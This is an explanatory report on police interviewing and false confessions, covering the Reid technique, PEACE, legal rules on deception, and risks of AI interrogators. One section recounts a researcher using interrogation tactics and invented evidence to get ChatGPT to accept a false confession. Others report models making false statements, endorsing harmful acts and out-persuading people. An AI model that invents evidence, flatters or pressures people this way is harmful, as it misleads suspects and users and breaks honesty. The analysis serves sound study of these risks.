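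The software should also stop partway through and call an officer if the witness:

- asks for a person, or says that they or someone else is in danger
- becomes distressed, or turns out to be a victim
- says something that suggests they took part in the crime
- is the only person who can identify a stranger
- keeps misunderstanding the questions, or asks the software what happened

An officer must be on call while the system is running, because someone in danger can't wait until Monday for a call back. When the software stops, it should tell the witness only that a person will take over and how soon. The officer should read the record before asking anything, so that the witness doesn't have to repeat what they've already said.

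## How suspects come to confess falsely, and which methods avoid it

If a witness says something that suggests they took part in a crime, police may begin to treat them as a suspect. An officer who thinks the suspect did it may then stop asking what happened and start trying to get a confession, which psychologists call accusatory interrogation. In an information-gathering interview, the officer tries to get a full and accurate account, whether or not it incriminates the suspect. Guilty people confess under both methods, but in experiments innocent people confess much more often under the accusatory one.

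### The Reid technique

The Reid technique, which John Reid began developing with Fred Inbau in the 1940s, is the most influential accusatory method in the United States. *Police-Induced Confessions, 2.0* (Kassin, Cleary and colleagues, 2025), which updates a standard scientific review from 2010, cites an estimate that two-thirds of American police executives have trained in the technique.

John E. Reid and Associates, the company that teaches the method, sets out three stages in *A Description of The Reid Technique*. The investigator first studies the facts of the case and decides which details to keep secret. The investigator then interviews the suspect without making accusations, listening to their story and asking some "behaviour-provoking" questions, such as what should happen to the person who committed the crime. The company expects most truthful people to name a suitably harsh punishment,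 while a liar may say that it depends. If the evidence and the interview point to guilt, the investigator begins a nine-step interrogation.

| Purpose | Steps | What the interrogator does |
|---|---|---|
| Confrontation | 1. Initial confrontation | Tells the suspect that the investigation shows they are guilty |
| Minimisation | 2. Theme development; 7. Alternative question | Offers a moral excuse for the crime, then a choice between two ways of having done it |
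| Blocking of denials | 3. Handling denials; 4. Overcoming objections; 5. Getting the suspect's attention; 6. Handling a passive mood | Cuts off denials, answers objections and keeps a tiring suspect listening to the excuse |
| Recording the confession | 8. Developing the details; 9. Converting the confession to a document | Asks for the full story and gets it in writing or on tape |

The company gives "Was this your idea or did your buddies talk you into it?" as an example of an alternative question, and either answer is an admission.

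Kassin and colleagues think the problem starts with the interview used to decide which suspects to interrogate. Ordinary people distinguish lies from truth about 54% of the time, only slightly above chance, and training and experience do not significantly improve their accuracy. In one test, answers to the interview's behaviour-provoking questions did not predict who was guilty. An investigator who mistakes an innocent person's nervousness for a sign of guilt will therefore begin an interrogation that assumes guilt.

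An interrogator who assumes a suspect is guilty can make that suspect seem guilty. In a 2003 experiment, Kassin and two colleagues led some mock interrogators to expect a guilty suspect and others to expect an innocent one. Those who expected guilt asked more incriminating questions and pushed harder for a confession. Their suspects became defensive, and people who later listened to the recordings tended to judge these suspects guilty even when they were innocent.

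### Misuse or method

John E. Reid and Associates blames false confessions on interrogators who break its rules, for example by making threats, promising leniency or questioning someone for too long. In *Correcting Misinformation About the Reid Technique* (2025), the company tells investigators to interrogate only people whom the evidence implicates, to avoid lying about decisive evidence, and to reconsider if a suspect still denies the crime after three or four hours. It also objects that most lie-detection experiments use students with little to lose and interviewers without proper training. *False Confessions*, a review that the company hosts on its website, similarly criticizes research on confessions.

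Records of real cases partly support the company. Steven Drizin and Richard Leo collected 125 proven false confessions in the United States. The interrogations averaged 16.3 hours in the 47 cases where the length was known. American investigators estimated that a typical interrogation lasts 1.6 hours. At least 73% of the 47 interrogations lasted more than six hours, and in those cases an officer who followed the company's advice would have stopped to reconsider long before the end.

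Misuse is a weaker explanation for the effects of minimisation, which is central to the method. The company forbids even implied promises of leniency. But in 1991 Kassin and Karlyn McNall gave people one of three versions of a real murder interrogation. In one the detective promised leniency, in another he only blamed the victim, and in the third he did neither. Those who read the version blaming the victim expected a lighter sentence than those who read the third, as if the detective had promised one. Reid's manual attributes such inferences to suspects' wishful thinking, but these readers had nothing to gain. Interrogators can apparently follow the company's rule and still convey a promise of leniency.

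Poor training can't explain the case that made Reid famous either. Darrel Parker, who was innocent, confessed to Reid himself that he had raped and murdered his wife. The Intercept reports that Parker eventually won a $500,000 settlement. Reid's company has since added many safeguards, but Wicklander-Zulawski, another large Chicago training firm, stopped teaching the technique in 2017, citing the risk of false confessions.

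### Three kinds of false confession

Psychologists usually divide false confessions into voluntary, compliant and internalised ones, a scheme that Kassin and Lawrence Wrightsman proposed in 1985.

People make voluntary false confessions without any pressure from police. About 200 people came forward to confess to the 1932 kidnapping of the aviator Charles Lindbergh's baby son. Some people who do this want fame or cannot tell fact from fantasy, but the most common motive may be to protect someone else. In one survey, 17% of young detainees said they had falsely confessed to police, about half of them to shield another person.

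In a compliant false confession, the suspect knows they are innocent but confesses to escape the interrogation or get something they have been led to expect. In 1989, after long interrogations, five teenagers confessed to attacking a jogger in New York's Central Park. Each admitted to only a minor part and expected to go home afterwards. They took back their confessions immediately, but juries convicted them, and it took 13 years to clear their names.

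In an internalised false confession, the suspect comes to believe the accusation. Peter Reilly was 18 when he found his mother dying in 1973. During hours of questioning, police told him that he had failed an infallible lie-detector test. He began to doubt himself, then reasoned that "it really looks like I did it", and finally described a vivid memory of cutting her throat. A court convicted him, but he was released and cleared soon afterwards.

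Being innocent protects suspects less than people expect, partly because they rely on it. In a mock-crime experiment, 81% of innocent participants gave up their right to silence and a lawyer, compared with 36% of guilty ones. Many of the innocent participants said they did so because they had nothing to hide. Jeffrey Deskovic, who spent 16 years in prison for a rape and murder he did not commit, said he had told the police what they wanted to hear because he thought it would all be OK in the end.

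### How common they are among known wrongful convictions

Three organisations keep counts of wrongful convictions. The figures below run to 2024 and come from Kassin and colleagues.

| Source | Cases | Share with a false confession | Share in homicide cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Registry of Exonerations, US | Over 3,600 since 1989 | 13% | 23% |
| Innocence Project, US | DNA exonerations only | Nearly 30% | 61% |
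| European Registry of Exonerations | 136 in 20 countries | 37% | Up to 52% |

The Innocence Project's share is higher than the national registry's partly because the Innocence Project also counts cases in which a co-defendant's false confession implicated the innocent person. These percentages don't show how many confessions are false. They exclude people whom police released before trial, people who pleaded guilty to a lesser charge, and prisoners who have never proved their innocence.

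### How leaked details make a false confession convincing

Investigators often judge a confession by whether it contains facts that only the culprit could know. This test fails if the police have already revealed those facts to the suspect.

For *Substance of False Confessions* (2010), the law professor Brandon Garrett studied trial transcripts and recorded confessions from 40 of the first 250 people in the United States to be exonerated by DNA tests. Many had given detailed accounts of crimes they knew nothing about, because police had introduced the important facts during questioning. According to the ABA Journal's *False Confessions Often Filled with Details Supplied, Perhaps Unwittingly, by Police*, it is unclear whether the officers did so on purpose. Twenty-six of the 40 were mentally disabled or under 18.

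Bruce Godschalk's confession to a rape in Pennsylvania shows how persuasive such details can be. According to Garrett's summary, Godschalk knew that the attacker had climbed in through a window, that the victim had been reading a magazine and that her bedside lamp was on. Police denied giving suspects such information, so a jury that believed the police had little reason to doubt his guilt.

Leaked details can also make two false confessions seem to confirm each other. Police in North Carolina claimed that the brothers Henry McCollum and Leon Brown, who both had intellectual disabilities, had separately described how a murder victim died. Both were innocent, and Garrett argues in the Death Penalty Information Center's *False and Contaminated Confessions Prevalent in Death Row Exonerations* that the police must therefore have told them these details.

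*Contaminated Confessions Revisited* (Garrett, 2015) adds 26 false confessions to the original 40. It reports nine cases in which courts convicted people even though DNA tests had already excluded them.

The Reid company also warns against revealing details of the crime to suspects, and its manual recommends a stronger check on confessions, which is to look for information the police did not already have, such as where to find the weapon. If that information proves correct, the police cannot have supplied it. For the other details, a full recording shows who mentioned each one first.

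### The computer-crash experiments

Researchers can rarely isolate the effect of one tactic in real cases, so for *The Social Psychology of False Confessions* (1996), Kassin and Katherine Kiechel accused students of something harmless. The students did a reaction-time task on a computer, at a fast or slow pace, and were told not to press a particular key. The computer then crashed, and the experimenter accused them of pressing the key. All were innocent, and at first they denied it. A woman posing as another participant, but working with the researchers, then said either that she had seen the student hit the key or that she had not.

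Overall, 69% of the students signed a confession. The rate was 94% among those accused by the false witness and 48% among the rest. Students who had worked at the fast pace and been accused by the witness were also more likely to believe they had done it, and to invent details of how it happened, than students who had worked slowly with no false witness.

Later teams found that false evidence still increased confessions when signing would cost the participant money. Children, adolescents and people who had gone a night without sleep were especially vulnerable. Even a bluff can produce false confessions. In experiments by Jennifer Perillo and Kassin, innocent people were more likely to confess if the experimenter said the computer had recorded their keystrokes. They apparently expected the recording to clear them later, which made signing seem less risky.

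Other attempts to get the same effect failed. *Interview and interrogation methods and their effects on true and false confessions* (Catlin, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) describes a version by J. Pete Blair in which neither false evidence nor other accusatory tactics made a difference. In another, researchers accused 55 students of breaking a lamp, and nobody confessed, with or without a false witness. People can doubt whether a finger slipped onto a key much more easily than whether they broke a lamp. The crash experiment may therefore be a better guide to suspects who are unsure of their memory, perhaps because they had been drinking, than to those who know exactly where they were.

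### The cheating experiment

Another limitation of the crash design is that nobody in it is guilty. A tactic that gets confessions from 90% of innocent people is useless as a test of guilt, but the usefulness of one that gets confessions from 10% depends on how many guilty people confess. Russano, Meissner and colleagues (2005), in *Investigating True and False Confessions Within a Novel Experimental Paradigm*, measured confession rates among both guilty and innocent people.

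The researchers paired each student with someone posing as another participant and gave the two some logic problems to solve together and others to solve alone. In half of the sessions, the partner asked for help with a problem they were meant to solve alone, and most students broke the rules by giving her the answer. In the other sessions she did not ask, so the student was innocent and knew it.

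An experimenter who did not know which students were guilty then said that both partners had given the same wrong answer. He added that the professor was upset and might treat it as cheating. He asked the student to sign a statement admitting it, and repeated the request up to three times if they refused. With some students he minimised the offence, saying things like "I'm sure you didn't realize what a big deal it was." He offered others a deal. If they signed, they would only have to come back for another session; otherwise they would face the professor. The remaining students got both tactics or neither.

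Russano and colleagues had results from 296 students after excluding people who were suspicious, wanted to leave or had refused to help their partner. About 72% of the guilty students and 20% of the innocent ones signed. Both tactics raised the rate in both groups. Innocent students rated the pressure they felt at 5.2 out of 10 when the experimenter used minimisation, compared with 3.5 without it. Minimisation made no significant difference to the pressure guilty students felt.

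### What a confession is worth

A confession is evidence of guilt only to the extent that guilty people are more likely to confess than innocent people. When interrogators used no tactic, 46% of guilty students and 6% of innocent ones confessed, so guilty students were 7.7 times as likely to confess.

The chance that a confessor is guilty also depends on how strong the case was before questioning. Suppose police question 100 people, each with a 20% chance of being guilty, and they respond as the students did. Without either tactic, about 9 of the 20 guilty people and 5 of the 80 innocent people confess, so 66% of the confessors are guilty. With both tactics, about 17 guilty and 34 innocent people confess, so only 34% of the confessors are guilty.

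The same calculation works for any starting chance of guilt. The investigator converts that chance into odds, so 20% becomes 1 to 4, or 0.25, and multiplies the odds by the ratio. With no tactic, the ratio is 7.67, so the new odds are 0.25 × 7.67 = 1.92, which is a 66% chance of guilt.

| Tactic | Guilty who confessed | Innocent who confessed | Ratio | Chance of guilt after confession, from 20% | Chance of guilt after confession, from 50% |
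|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 6% | 7.7 | 66% | 88% |
| Deal | 72% | 14% | 5.1 | 56% | 84% |
| Minimisation | 81% | 18% | 4.5 | 53% | 82% |
| Both | 87% | 43% | 2.0 | 34% | 67% |

*The last two columns are calculated from the confession rates that Russano and colleagues report.*

Pressure does make a refusal to confess stronger evidence of innocence. If 20% of suspects are guilty, then 13% of those who refuse to confess are guilty when the interrogator uses neither tactic, and 5% when the interrogator uses both tactics. But an interrogator who treats denials as resistance to overcome will gain little from this.

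The exact figures could easily have been different, because each group had only about 37 students. The 6% represents about two people, and a third false confession would have reduced the ratio from 7.7 to less than 6. Real suspects also have far more to lose by confessing, and may face many hours of questioning instead of a few requests. The general pattern is more dependable than the numbers, because once most guilty people are confessing, extra pressure can add few true confessions but could still add many false ones.

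The starting chance of guilt matters as much as the tactic. When police use both tactics, a confession is twice as likely to be true if that chance is 50% as if it is 20%. This supports Kassin and colleagues' recommendation that police should need evidence against someone before starting an accusatory interrogation, which the Reid company also advises. A hunch based on the person's body language would hardly raise the starting chance.

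### The PEACE model

England and Wales first tried to prevent false confessions with legal safeguards. From 1986, the Police and Criminal Evidence Act and its codes required police to record interviews with suspects, give detainees eight hours' rest in every 24, and provide an independent adult for vulnerable suspects. Many officers kept using pressure, and a 1987 police manual adapted the Reid technique for British use.

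The notorious wrongful convictions of the Guildford Four and the Birmingham Six, in two terrorism cases, led to a more thorough change. Police officers, psychologists and lawyers together developed a new national method, introduced in 1992, with five stages whose initials spell PEACE:

1. **Planning and preparation.** The interviewer reviews the evidence, works out what the suspect needs to explain and decides when to reveal what the police know.
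2. **Engage and explain.** The interviewer builds rapport and explains the suspect's rights, the purpose of the interview and how it will run.
3. **Account.** The suspect gives their version without interruption. The interviewer asks for more detail, sometimes with techniques from the cognitive interview, and then asks the suspect to explain any conflict with the evidence.
4. **Closure.** The interviewer sums up what the suspect has said, invites corrections and explains what will happen next.
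5. **Evaluation.** The interviewer checks the account against the other evidence and reviews how well they conducted the interview.

Under the principles of the PEACE model, interviewers may question persistently, reject a suspect's first answer and keep asking questions when the suspect stays silent. But they must keep an open mind and test what the suspect says against what they can establish independently.

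The early part of a good Reid interview can look much like a PEACE interview. In the Reid company's own training example, Dennis says he has not been to a murdered colleague's house for at least a month. Police have a neighbour's video of him going in that morning, but the interviewer has not mentioned it. A PEACE interviewer could do the same, then show Dennis the video and ask him to explain. He might confess, or he might admit to an embarrassing visit unrelated to the murder. The methods differ if the Reid investigator decides that Dennis is the killer and tells him so, because an innocent explanation will then sound to the investigator like another denial.

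After the change, researchers who studied recorded interviews in England found that officers sought information more often than they confronted suspects. Police forces in Australia, New Zealand and Norway have also adopted the approach, though Milne and May write that police in many places still use accusatory methods.

### The Méndez Principles

In 2021, international experts published a broader set of standards, the Principles on Effective Interviewing for Investigations and Information Gathering. They are commonly known as the Méndez Principles, after Juan Méndez, who had called for such standards in 2016 as the UN's special rapporteur on torture. They cover interviews with witnesses and victims as well as suspects.

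Under the six principles, interviewing should rest on science, law and ethics, and it should be a complete process for gathering reliable information, with legal safeguards throughout. Interviewers should identify and meet the needs of vulnerable people, and they need specific training. Their institutions should be open and accountable, and governments should put the principles into national law and practice. The principles do not bind governments, and they give an interviewer less guidance than PEACE does on what to do next. They are more useful for judging a whole system, because they also cover who trains interviewers and who investigates complaints.

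### Comparing the methods

Catlin and colleagues made the best comparison of the methods by combining 29 experiments from 1996 to 2023. In each experiment, people were accused of wrongdoing, and the researchers knew who was guilty and recorded who confessed. Some participants faced accusatory tactics, others an information-gathering interview, and others direct questioning, in which the interviewer simply asked whether they had done it or would sign a confession.

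The odds that an innocent person would confess were 4.4 times as high with accusatory tactics as with information gathering. If 10% of innocent people confessed in an information-gathering interview, for example, about 33% would do so under accusatory tactics. The plausible range is wide, from 1.8 to 11 times the odds, but even at the low end the odds are higher with accusatory tactics. Accusatory tactics also tripled the odds of a false confession compared with direct questioning.

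For guilty people, the odds of confessing were 2.4 times as high with information gathering as with direct questioning. The odds also seemed higher than with accusatory methods, but that difference could be due to chance. This result is therefore too weak to support the statement in the review's plain-language summary that information gathering produces more true confessions than accusatory methods. However, there is no sign that police would lose true confessions by giving up accusatory methods. Schell-Leugers and colleagues (2026) draw a similar conclusion from an earlier meta-analysis, in which information gathering and accusatory methods both produced more true confessions than direct questioning.

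Most participants were college students, more than half of the studies used the cheating design, and only one study is listed as using a professional interrogator. Studies that found no effect may have gone unpublished. The field is small, and several of the researchers who designed the experiments also helped to write the reviews. The Reid company is right that nobody has tested its full method, with trained investigators and real suspects, against PEACE. Such a trial would be hard to run, because researchers would seldom know for certain who was guilty. For now, the experiments and the known wrongful convictions both favour information gathering, and no comparable evidence favours accusation.

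### The chatbot that confessed

In 2026 Paul Heaton, a criminologist at the University of Pennsylvania's law school, tried Reid tactics on ChatGPT. As The Intercept reports, he accused it of hacking into his email and sending text messages to his contacts, which it could not have done. ChatGPT denied it, even when he said things would go better if it confessed. Heaton then lied about the evidence, claiming that a real OpenAI employee, whom he named, had told him about a flaw in the code that made the hacking possible. Finally, he drafted a confession and reworked it until ChatGPT accepted it.

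The final statement said that OpenAI's investigation had blamed a system associated with the chat, and that ChatGPT accepted this conclusion. It included no memory of the hacking and no explanation of how it was done.

Kassin told The Intercept that if ChatGPT can be led to confess without stress, tiredness or lack of sleep, it is hard to see who would be safe. But a person accused of breaking into a house usually remembers where they were that night, while ChatGPT had no such memory to compare with Heaton's story and no way to check the story with OpenAI. If the story had been true, accepting it would have been reasonable. The confession may also be another example of sycophancy. Fear of prison and the wish to get out of a locked room weigh heavily on a human suspect's decision, but neither applied to ChatGPT.

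The test was also one person's weekend experiment, and he kept changing tactics until something worked. To find out which tactic mattered, a researcher would need to run many separate conversations with and without each one, including some in which the accusation was true. That would measure how easily a particular model gives in, but evidence that people confess falsely would still have to come from people.

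## What changes when an AI system questions a suspect

No published experiment appears to have had an AI system interrogate people and counted how many guilty and innocent people confessed. A comparison with human interrogators therefore has to combine psychological research on false confessions with experiments in which language models try to persuade volunteers.

### The causes of false confession

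| Cause | How AI could weaken it | How AI could strengthen it | Evidence from AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presumption of guilt | A model that reads only text forms no hunch from a nervous face | It may build its questions on the police theory in its case notes | Measured only with child avatars |
| Length | A timer can end every session on schedule | The software never needs to stop | Persistence measured, but only in short chats |
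| Isolation | A lawyer could join from anywhere | Nobody in the room may notice that the suspect is ill or confused | None, so both effects are inferred |
| Promises | Stored wording can leave out every offer | A sympathetic model may excuse the crime and so hint at leniency | Agreement measured, but not with suspects |
| False evidence | Software can restrict the model to approved exhibits | The model may invent evidence, or police may use AI to fake it | False statements measured, but not with suspects |
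| Leaked details | A model that never receives the secret facts cannot reveal them | A model with the whole file may reveal them in any question | None, so both effects are inferred |

Case notes are harder to handle with suspects than with witnesses. An operator can withhold them from an AI system that interviews a witness, but a fair interviewer must eventually show the suspect the evidence and ask for an explanation. The software could withhold the notes from the AI system until the suspect has finished giving an account. The operator could also keep facts that only the culprit would know out of the system altogether, which is more reliable than asking a detective not to mention them. But if a police force's standard case summary describes the suspect as "the offender", that wording could bias every interview the system conducts.

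Models and people differ most clearly in persistence. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) assigned people and models to argue for particular answers to reasoning questions. The human persuaders abandoned their position in 6% of 614 conversations, and GPT-5 did so in none of 702. Interrogations also end partly because detectives get tired. A model can keep going until the suspect gives in, so an interrogation by a model needs a time limit that neither the model nor the officer can override.

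A model may also minimise a crime without anyone telling it to. In the experiments on sycophancy, models endorsed nearly half of the harmful acts people described to them. If a model told a suspect that anyone might have snapped in that situation, the suspect could take the remark as a hint of a lighter sentence, as readers of the 1991 interrogation transcripts did. A filter for offers and deals would miss such a remark. Nobody seems to have counted how often models make them to suspects.

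Models can also produce false evidence without being told to. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, models made false statements in 94% of the conversations in which they argued for a wrong answer, and in 7% of those in which they argued for the right one. Some of the unnecessary errors were about the height of Mount Everest on a shrunken Earth, but a model that invented a fingerprint match while questioning a suspect could do far more damage.

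### How strongly language models persuade volunteers

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then discussed it by text with a model that argued either for or against it, and rated their belief again.

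| Model | Change when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o restricted to accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

*Average change in belief, in points out of 100.*

Most of the models could raise belief about as well as they could lower it. GPT-5.2 was the exception. It usually argued against the theory even when assigned to promote it, so belief fell by 14 points. People who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, while frequent users were harder to persuade.

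Restricting GPT-4o to accurate claims made it about two-thirds less effective at promoting the theories. In about 15% of those conversations it did not argue for the theory at all. In the rest it could still mislead people by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out the context. A rule against lying would therefore make an AI interrogator safer, but the interrogator could still mislead a suspect unfairly, for example by telling him that his phone was near the victim's house on the night of the murder without mentioning that he lives next door.

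These participants were unsure from the start, whereas most innocent suspects know they are innocent. One of the experiments by Jones and colleagues comes closer to that situation. In it, 420 students answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant or saw only its one-line recommendation. The last question was always one the student had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%, and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. It had been right about all four earlier questions for some students and wrong about all four for others. Half of the students learned the correct answer after each question.

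| Did students find out the correct answers? | Assistant had been right four times | Assistant had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 67% | 21% |
| No | 38% | 48% |

*Share of students whom the assistant talked out of a correct answer in conversation.*

Students who never found out the answers did not learn to distrust an assistant that was always wrong. The difference between 38% and 48% could be due to chance. The conversation itself had a large effect, since the one-line recommendation persuaded fewer than 20% of the students who got no feedback. A suspect under interrogation rarely learns whether the interrogator's claims are true, and the closest substitute for that feedback is a lawyer who has seen the evidence.

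In another of the experiments, the adviser was either GPT-5 or another volunteer. GPT-5 succeeded in 83% of conversations and the volunteers in 65%, but these figures include conversations where the adviser supported the answer the person already preferred. On the last question, where the adviser always disagreed, GPT-5 succeeded 90% of the time after a perfect record and 55% after a mixed one. For the volunteers, the figures were 51% and 45%.

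The volunteers were not trained persuaders, but experts may do no better. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that models were more persuasive than a group that included elite debaters, who had time to prepare and could win up to £1,000. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that conversations with models moved opinion on immigration by 0.203 scale points, compared with 0.135 for a short video of a human advocate, though a video cannot answer objections.

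Models can also adapt to the person. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites a study of 900 people in which the odds of persuasion were 81% higher with GPT-4 that had personal information about its opponent than with a human who had none. Because both the persuader and the information differed, the comparison does not show how much the personal information contributed. A police system would have far more information, such as a suspect's messages and criminal record. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) reports that models persuaded people by voice as well as by text, although only 24 people took part in the voice test.

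### Why a detainee is different

As in the confession experiments, these volunteers had far less at stake than a real suspect, and they could leave. Fear of prison makes a suspect harder to persuade, but being unable to leave makes a confession more likely. The percentages from the persuasion experiments could therefore be too high or too low for interrogations.

The experiments also measure belief, whereas people who make compliant false confessions still know that they are innocent. But they may come to believe that denial is hopeless, because they have no direct knowledge of what a jury will think or how strong the police case is. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people were generally easier to persuade the less confident they were, so an AI interrogator may be more dangerous when it describes a suspect's prospects than when it tells him what he did. This is an inference, but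 researchers could test it by asking participants in a mock-crime experiment, before and after the interview, how likely they think they are to be punished.

Those experiments also provide little evidence about six hours of questioning, when hunger and lack of sleep begin to matter. The conversations lasted five minutes at most, and the longer ones were no more persuasive than the shorter ones.

The effects of persuasion are also harder to reverse in a police station. Costello and colleagues gave people a second conversation that corrected the model's false claims, and belief in the conspiracy theory fell below its starting level. A suspect who has signed a confession may get the correction too late. *Deepfakes in Interrogations* (Logan, 2025) describes how police who have a confession often treat the case as solved and stop looking at other suspects. Witnesses may change their accounts to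 fit the confession.

### False evidence made with AI

American police have long lied to suspects about evidence, and generative AI makes it easy to show them convincing fakes. As of April 2025, Logan, a law professor at Florida State University, had found no reported case of police using a deepfake (a realistic AI-made image, video or recording) in an interrogation, but expects it to happen.

Experiments with older editing techniques suggest that fake video can lead people to give false testimony or make false confessions. In a 2010 study that Logan describes, 60 students did a gambling task and then heard that another student had cheated. Nearly half of those who saw a doctored video of the cheating were willing to testify that they had witnessed it, compared with one in ten of those who had only been told about it. In another experiment, nearly everyone who saw a fake video of their own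 supposed misconduct confessed to it, and they did so sooner than people who only heard that a video existed.

*Synthetic Human Memories* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2024) tested AI-edited pictures on 200 people. Participants looked at 24 photographs for two minutes, played Pac-Man for another two, and then saw a second set labelled as AI-enhanced. For two of the four groups, AI had altered 12 of these pictures, for example by adding a military vehicle or changing a woman's expression. Everyone then answered questions about the original photographs.

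| Second set of pictures | False memories, out of 12 | Confidence in them, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 2.27 (18.9%) | 4.54 |
| AI videos made from the originals | 2.84 (23.7%) | 4.38 |
| AI-edited photographs | 3.77 (31.4%) | 5.03 |
| AI videos made from edited photographs | 4.64 (38.7%) | 5.41 |

*Averages for each group.*

Editing the photographs added 12.5 percentage points to the rate of false memories, and editing and animating them added 19.8. The label did not prevent the effect. It may have reduced it, but there was no unlabelled group for comparison.

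The researchers counted every wrong answer as a false memory, so the figures include some guesses. Participants also saw two similar sets of pictures within minutes of each other and may have confused them. The photographs showed strangers and public events. As with the computer-crash experiments, the results may apply best to suspects who are unsure of their memory. If suspects are sure of their memory, a fake video is more likely to convince them that nobody will believe them.

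### US law on police deception

American courts can admit a confession only if the suspect gave it voluntarily. Judges decide from all the circumstances whether the police overcame the suspect's will. In *Frazier v. Cupp* (1969), police had falsely told a murder suspect that another man had implicated him. The Supreme Court held that the lie was relevant but did not make the confession involuntary. Lower courts have since admitted confessions obtained with lies about fingerprints, DNA and surveillance footage.

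Courts disagree about whether police may show a suspect evidence they have fabricated. The leading case against the practice is *State v. Cayward* (1989), in which Florida police typed two false laboratory reports linking a man to a sexual assault, one on a state agency's letterhead and the other on a testing company's. He had repeatedly denied the crime, but confessed after seeing them. The appeal court barred all such documents, partly because an official-looking report puts more pressure on a suspect than a spoken lie. It also worried that someone might later find a fake report in a file and think it was real.

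A New Jersey appeal court drew the same line in *State v. Patton* (2003). Police had recorded an officer pretending to be an eyewitness and played the tape to the suspect, who confessed. Kentucky's highest court took a middle position in *Gray v. Commonwealth* (2016), a case about a fake DNA report. Kentucky judges must presume that such a document makes a confession unconstitutional unless the prosecution shows that it neither overwhelmed the suspect nor played a critical part in the confession. But according to Logan, most courts that have considered the question allow fabricated evidence. Nevada's supreme court saw no real difference between describing a false report and showing one. Whether police could legally use a deepfake would therefore depend on the state.

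Logan wants a complete ban on deepfakes in interrogations. People are poor at spotting them, and many assume that police are not allowed to fake evidence. A court may never examine the tactic, because most cases end in a guilty plea and the defendant may not learn before pleading that the evidence was false. In *Police and AI*, Brickey (2026) calls on state legislatures to ban AI-made false evidence before police begin using it. *Deepfakes in Criminal Investigations* (2025) is more permissive and considers what investigators would need to do to use deepfakes responsibly.

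Police might lose few confessions if they were banned from lying about evidence. When the criminologist Richard Leo observed real interrogations, 83% of suspects confessed after police lied about the evidence, and 78% did so after police presented real evidence. The two figures come from different cases, so even that small gap may have had other causes.

Some states give suspects under 18 more protection. Illinois and Oregon passed the first such laws in 2021, and California and several other states have followed. In Illinois and Oregon, courts presume a confession is inadmissible if an officer knowingly deceived the young person to get it. If an AI interrogator cited a nonexistent fingerprint match and no officer noticed, it is unclear whether anyone would have knowingly deceived the suspect, so the presumption might not apply.

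### The law in England and Wales

The Police and Criminal Evidence Act makes lying to suspects about evidence much riskier for the prosecution, though it contains no outright ban on lying to them. If the defence challenges a confession, the prosecution must prove that police did not get it by oppression or through anything said or done that was likely to make a confession unreliable. A judge can also exclude evidence that would make the trial unfair. In *R v Mason* (1987), police falsely told an arson suspect and his solicitor that they had found his fingerprint on glass from the bottle used to start the fire. He confessed, but the Court of Appeal quashed his conviction.

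The reliability test does not depend on whether anyone meant to deceive the suspect, so it should cover a false statement by an AI interrogator, including one the model made up. No reported judgment appears to have decided the point. To answer a challenge under this test, a police force would need a complete record of what the software said.

### AI personas online

Police already use AI to get statements from people who do not know they are talking to the police. In October 2026, *Cops Used AI Generated Photos of a Child* (Cole, 2026) reported the arrest of a school maintenance worker who had allegedly tried to meet a persona he took for a 15-year-old boy. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of that report, *Livonia Police AI Teen Photo Sting, Clearview, Flock* (2026), AI generated the profile photograph, but an officer in Livonia, Michigan, rather than an AI, posed as the boy in the messages.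 The account comes from a police affidavit that no court has yet tested.

Police in Connecticut similarly use AI to make undercover officers look like minors, according to *Conn. Police Use AI to Appear Younger in Online Predator Investigations* (2026). In both places, AI supplies a disguise, and a person still decides what to say.

Criminal Legal News' *AI Honeypots* describes Overwatch, a product of the American company Massive Blue, whose chatbots pose as teenagers, escorts, pimps and protesters. In Pinal County, Arizona, the system had led to no arrests after six months. Overwatch is also meant to collect information about "college protestors", which raises concerns about free speech as well as the reliability of what people tell it.

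A person chatting online can leave at any time, so these conversations involve little of the pressure that produces false confessions in custody. They also lack the safeguards of questioning in custody. American police don't have to give the Miranda warning about the rights to silence and a lawyer unless they are questioning someone in custody, and a person who thinks they are talking to a teenager has no reason to ask for a lawyer. People also boast, joke and play roles online, sometimes with others they assume are doing the same.

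A chatbot persona can make this worse by suggesting the crime. If it proposes a meeting, a price or a target and the person types "ok", the reply may only be compliance. Investigators can test such a chat as they would a confession, by checking who first mentioned each part of the plan.

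## Interviewing job applicants

Job applicants talk mostly about themselves, and employers expect them to pick stories that make them look good. Psychologists call this impression management, which means adjusting what you show to suit your audience.

An AI interviewer can distort a job interview without changing anyone's memory. If it replies "Great, we love people who use data" to one answer, the applicant will probably bring up data again in the next. Applicants' beliefs about the person or system judging them can also influence their answers before they hear the first question. As a result, the employer may pass over a better candidate for one who guessed what the interviewer wanted to hear.

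### How a voice interview runs

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) studied Anna AI, a voice agent that the recruitment company PSG Global Solutions uses to interview applicants for call-centre jobs in the Philippines. Speech recognition software turns the applicant's words into text, a language model writes the reply, and a speech synthesiser reads it aloud. This has to happen quickly, because long pauses break up the conversation and can make applicants nervous.

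Anna AI begins by saying that it is an AI and that a human recruiter will review the interview and make the decision. It then follows the same guide that the company's recruiters use, which covers up to 14 topics, and bases its follow-up questions on the applicant's answers. The early questions are practical, such as where the applicant lives and which shifts they can work. Later ones deal with career goals, experience and education, and at the end the applicant can ask about the job. A full interview takes 10 to 20 minutes.

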